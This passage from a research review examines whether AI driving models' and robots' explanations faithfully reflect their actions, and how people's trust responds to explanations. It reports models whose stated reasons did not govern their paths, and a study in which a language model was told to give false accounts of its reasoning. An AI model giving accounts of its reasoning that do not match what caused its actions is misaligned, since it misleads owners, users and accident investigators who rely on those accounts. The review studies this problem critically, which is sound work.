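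Finally, they left everything unedited and checked whether a car that announced a move to the left or right ended up on that side. With AutoVLA, it did in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. With Alpamayo 1.5, it did in only 71 of 155 scenes, and with Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance.

AutoVLA therefore had the best match between words and path, although rewriting its words barely changed the path. This may be because AutoVLA receives a driving instruction along with the images, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. Someone who only compared its text with its driving would greatly overestimate how much the text affects the driving.

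The Alpamayo models may have scored poorly because of how the researchers measured direction. They classified each path as left or right by where it ended relative to the car's starting direction. In their examples, the moves Alpamayo announces are slight shifts around an obstacle. On a road that curves to the right, a car can shift left within its lane, as Alpamayo's text stated, and still end up far to the right. Measuring each path against the lane markings would show how many of Alpamayo 1.5's 84 apparent contradictions are real.

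## How do a robot's explanations affect the people who hear them?

A robot's owner usually hears a single explanation and can't edit the trace or rerun the camera images to test it. For the owner, a good explanation helps them rely on the robot when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. An explanation that raises trust in both cases isn't good by this standard, because it makes people more likely to accept the robot's mistakes.

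### Trust and skill came from different parts

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, compared what makes people trust a robot with what makes the robot good at its job. Their robot learned to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps, from 64 demonstrations by people wearing force-sensing gloves. A planner learned which sequences of actions open a bottle, and a touch model chose the next action from the forces on the gripper. The robot succeeded most often when it used both. On the hardest cap, which opens only when pinched at certain points, the touch model did better than the planner.

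The researchers then showed 150 people two videos of the robot, one in which it opened a bottle and one in which it failed. One group saw only the videos. A second group also saw the planner's steps as they happened, a third also saw the forces on the gripper, a fourth saw both, and a fifth saw a written summary at the end. Everyone rated their trust in the robot's ability from 0 to 100 and then predicted its actions in a new video that came with no explanation.

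Both groups that saw the planner's steps trusted the robot more. Seeing the forces alone made no clear difference, although the robot needed them for the hardest cap. The written summary, the closest of the four to a home robot's spoken answer, made people's predictions more accurate but didn't raise their trust.

Edmonds and colleagues treat higher trust as the goal. But every group watched the same robot succeed once and fail once, so the groups that trusted it more may not have judged its ability more accurately. The predictions are better evidence that people learned something about the robot.

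An explanation's effect on trust may also be temporary. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), the effect faded as people watched more trials. The participants' survey answers didn't reflect the changes in their trust, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on questionnaires.

### Helping someone fix a failure

Explanations have a more practical use when a robot is stuck and needs a person's help. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, simulated a robot that had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter and failed for one of six reasons. The 70 people in the analysis first diagnosed six failures without explanations, then twelve more with one of four kinds of explanation or, in a control group, with none.

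When an object was hidden, the shortest explanation was only that the robot could not find it. The longest also gave the last step the robot had completed (scanning the objects in front of it) and the reason for the failure (something hid the object from view). People were better at identifying the cause when the explanation included the reason than when it named only the failed action. The longest version worked best overall, even for faults inside the robot that the pictures didn't show.

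In a second study of 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations for failures in an office it had not trained on. People identified the causes about as well with these explanations as with ones the researchers wrote. The scores combine all the explanations, right or wrong, so they can't show whether a wrong explanation misled anyone.

A correct message is less useful to someone who doesn't know its terms. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had three language models write 24 messages in which a robot in an online game asked for help, for example with connecting two of its parts. Seventy people acted on these requests in 560 trials, and succeeded 73.9 percent of the time when they could see reference information, such as labels on the parts, and 57.5 percent of the time when they could not. With requests written by people, the figures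 were 76.2 and 47.9 percent, but these came from a separate study, so they don't prove that the models write better requests. In the repair task, people without labels did better when a human-written request described a part's shape or color as well as naming it.

### Following a robot that is wrong

Experiments like these mostly test correct explanations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, a real robot arm told people which feature of a task it was unsure about, and the researchers made sure it always named the right one. A home robot will sometimes be wrong, and people may follow it anyway.

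Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led 42 volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles, while for others it stopped and a researcher said it had broken down. Smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had entered through. According to Robinette, all of them followed it, however badly it had performed earlier.

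People began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other possible reasons for their behavior. The volunteers may have known they were not in danger, or thought the experiment required them to follow. The robot gave no reasons for its directions, so the experiment shows how much people may trust a robot without an explanation.

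People may accept a robot's suggestions uncritically even when it can explain them. In *Let people fail!* (2024), people learned a task with a humanoid robot or a virtual agent that could explain its suggestions. Most often, they gave up their own idea for a move and took the suggested one, and the researchers believe they did so uncritically.

The most detailed measurements come from written answers rather than robots. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were meant to be too hard for them to check. Each person judged eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracy and the share of right answers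 accepted.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% |
| A summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 47% |

The trace and the one-sided argument made people much more willing to accept right answers but no better at rejecting wrong ones. People who were given arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers least often. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of five or six points could be due to chance.

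Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, but their data don't fully support this. People who saw the trace judged 60.4 percent of the answers correctly, while people who saw only the answer judged 53.8 percent correctly. Those who saw arguments on both sides did as well as those who saw the trace. A robot could still use the two-sided format, such as by telling its owner, "The floor looked dry, but my last image of it is two hours old."

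*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for advice from an AI system. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, but did not measurably change how often they overrode wrong advice. The paper warns against reading this as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

However, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) summarizes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to understand. In theory, people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and a clear explanation reduces that effort. Such explanations could reduce over-reliance on a robot's claims about the world, which an owner can often check at a glance, but not on its claims about what caused a choice.

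### True reasons and merely plausible ones

Testing whether people can detect an unfaithful explanation requires comparing it with a faithful one for the same action. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *What Did My Car Say?* They showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car that always drove correctly. Each person saw every scene three times, with a different explanation each time. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, the true explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist, and a third also gave the wrong action, merging to the right.

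| Measure | True explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the driving, even though the driving was identical. This may be sensible, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist could make a worse mistake later, though Kaufman and colleagues call the result surprising. Viewers could see the errors on screen, so the study tested whether explanations were correct, not whether they were faithful. Viewers would probably have rated an unfaithful explanation that matched the video the same as a faithful one.

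*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) compared people's trust in written responses with faithful and unfaithful explanations. To produce the unfaithful ones, researchers told a language model to give false accounts of its reasoning. People trusted these responses less when they ranked several side by side. When they saw responses one at a time, they trusted those with unfaithful explanations just as much, according to the summary by Palod and colleagues. A robot's owner normally gets one response at a time. The study assumed, without testing, that the model's other explanations were faithful.

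Recent studies of robots whose explanations came from a language model have not made this comparison. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-legged guide robot with 12 people, two of them blind or visually impaired and ten wearing eye masks. Claude Haiku 4.5 turned the robot's detected obstacles and planned route into phrases of up to eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right". People generally gave the highest ratings when the model received both the obstacles and the route and spoke every three seconds. They gave lower ratings when it spoke every two seconds and received a longer history of camera frames.

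Trust in the guide robot correlated strongly with satisfaction with its explanations, but the same questionnaire measured both. The researchers didn't test deliberately false explanations, so satisfied users might trust those just as much.

*Trust Through Transparency* (Sotomi, Kodi and Arab, 2025) found that most of its 30 participants preferred a robot that explained its navigation in real time. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* reports that people trusted and accepted robots more when researchers made the robots more explainable. Neither result shows whether the added trust was justified. Two papers from 2026, *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* and *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, leave experiments on trust to future work. There is therefore almost no evidence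 on how people respond to a robot's faithful and merely plausible reasons.

### What standards and law ask for

IEEE 7001, a 2021 engineering standard, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from level 0 to 5, with separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. On the scale for users, a robot at level 3 can answer "Why did you just do that?" and one at level 4 can also answer "What would you do if…?"

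The standard defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a system's behavior, so an invented reason should not count. But the levels describe what kinds of answers a system can give, not how to test experimentally whether those answers are faithful. "What if" answers are easier for an owner to test, because the owner can often set up the situation and watch what the system does.

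Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but it covers few of the things a robot does. It applies when an organization uses a listed high-risk system, such as one for hiring, credit scoring or emergency patient triage, to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

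That list does not include fetching a mug or making an ordinary driving maneuver. The Act's obligations for users of AI also don't apply to people who use it for personal, nonprofessional purposes, such as the owner of a home robot. A hospital robot that ranked emergency patients could be covered, but the patient's right would apply to the ranking, not to the robot's route through the ward.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

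### Stated reasons as evidence after an accident

Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering publisher, suggests that a car running NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super could justify a maneuver in a legal dispute and so help establish cause and effect. It adds that the model has yet to be shown to work in real traffic.

A driving model's stated reason can show why a car made a maneuver only if the maneuver depended on that reason. Manalu and colleagues point out that existing evaluations of driving models don't directly test this. In their tests of two earlier Alpamayo models, the path didn't always change when the reason did. A court could treat the text as a record of what the model wrote, but it would need tests of the version in the car before treating it as the cause of what the car did.

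An event recorder provides a different kind of evidence. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight recorder to continuously log sensor data and the robot's internal state. New cars in the EU already need a simpler device that saves data such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash.

Suppose a car hits a cyclist just after its model wrote "slow down for the cyclist". A tamper-resistant record could show whether the cyclist was in view, when the model wrote the sentence and when the brakes came on. If the car never slowed down, the record would contradict the text. An explanation written after the crash would be much weaker evidence, because the model could base it on what investigators already know and might give a different answer if they asked again.

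Even a perfect log wouldn't show that the sentence caused the braking. But if the recorder also saved the camera images, the model version and any random numbers the model used, experts could test the stated reason by rerunning the decision with the sentence or the images changed.

In its model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the model that talks and plans for Google's own robots, Google DeepMind currently prohibits safety-critical use. The ban covers healthcare, transportation and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. That could arguably include telling an elderly person whether the bathroom floor is dry.
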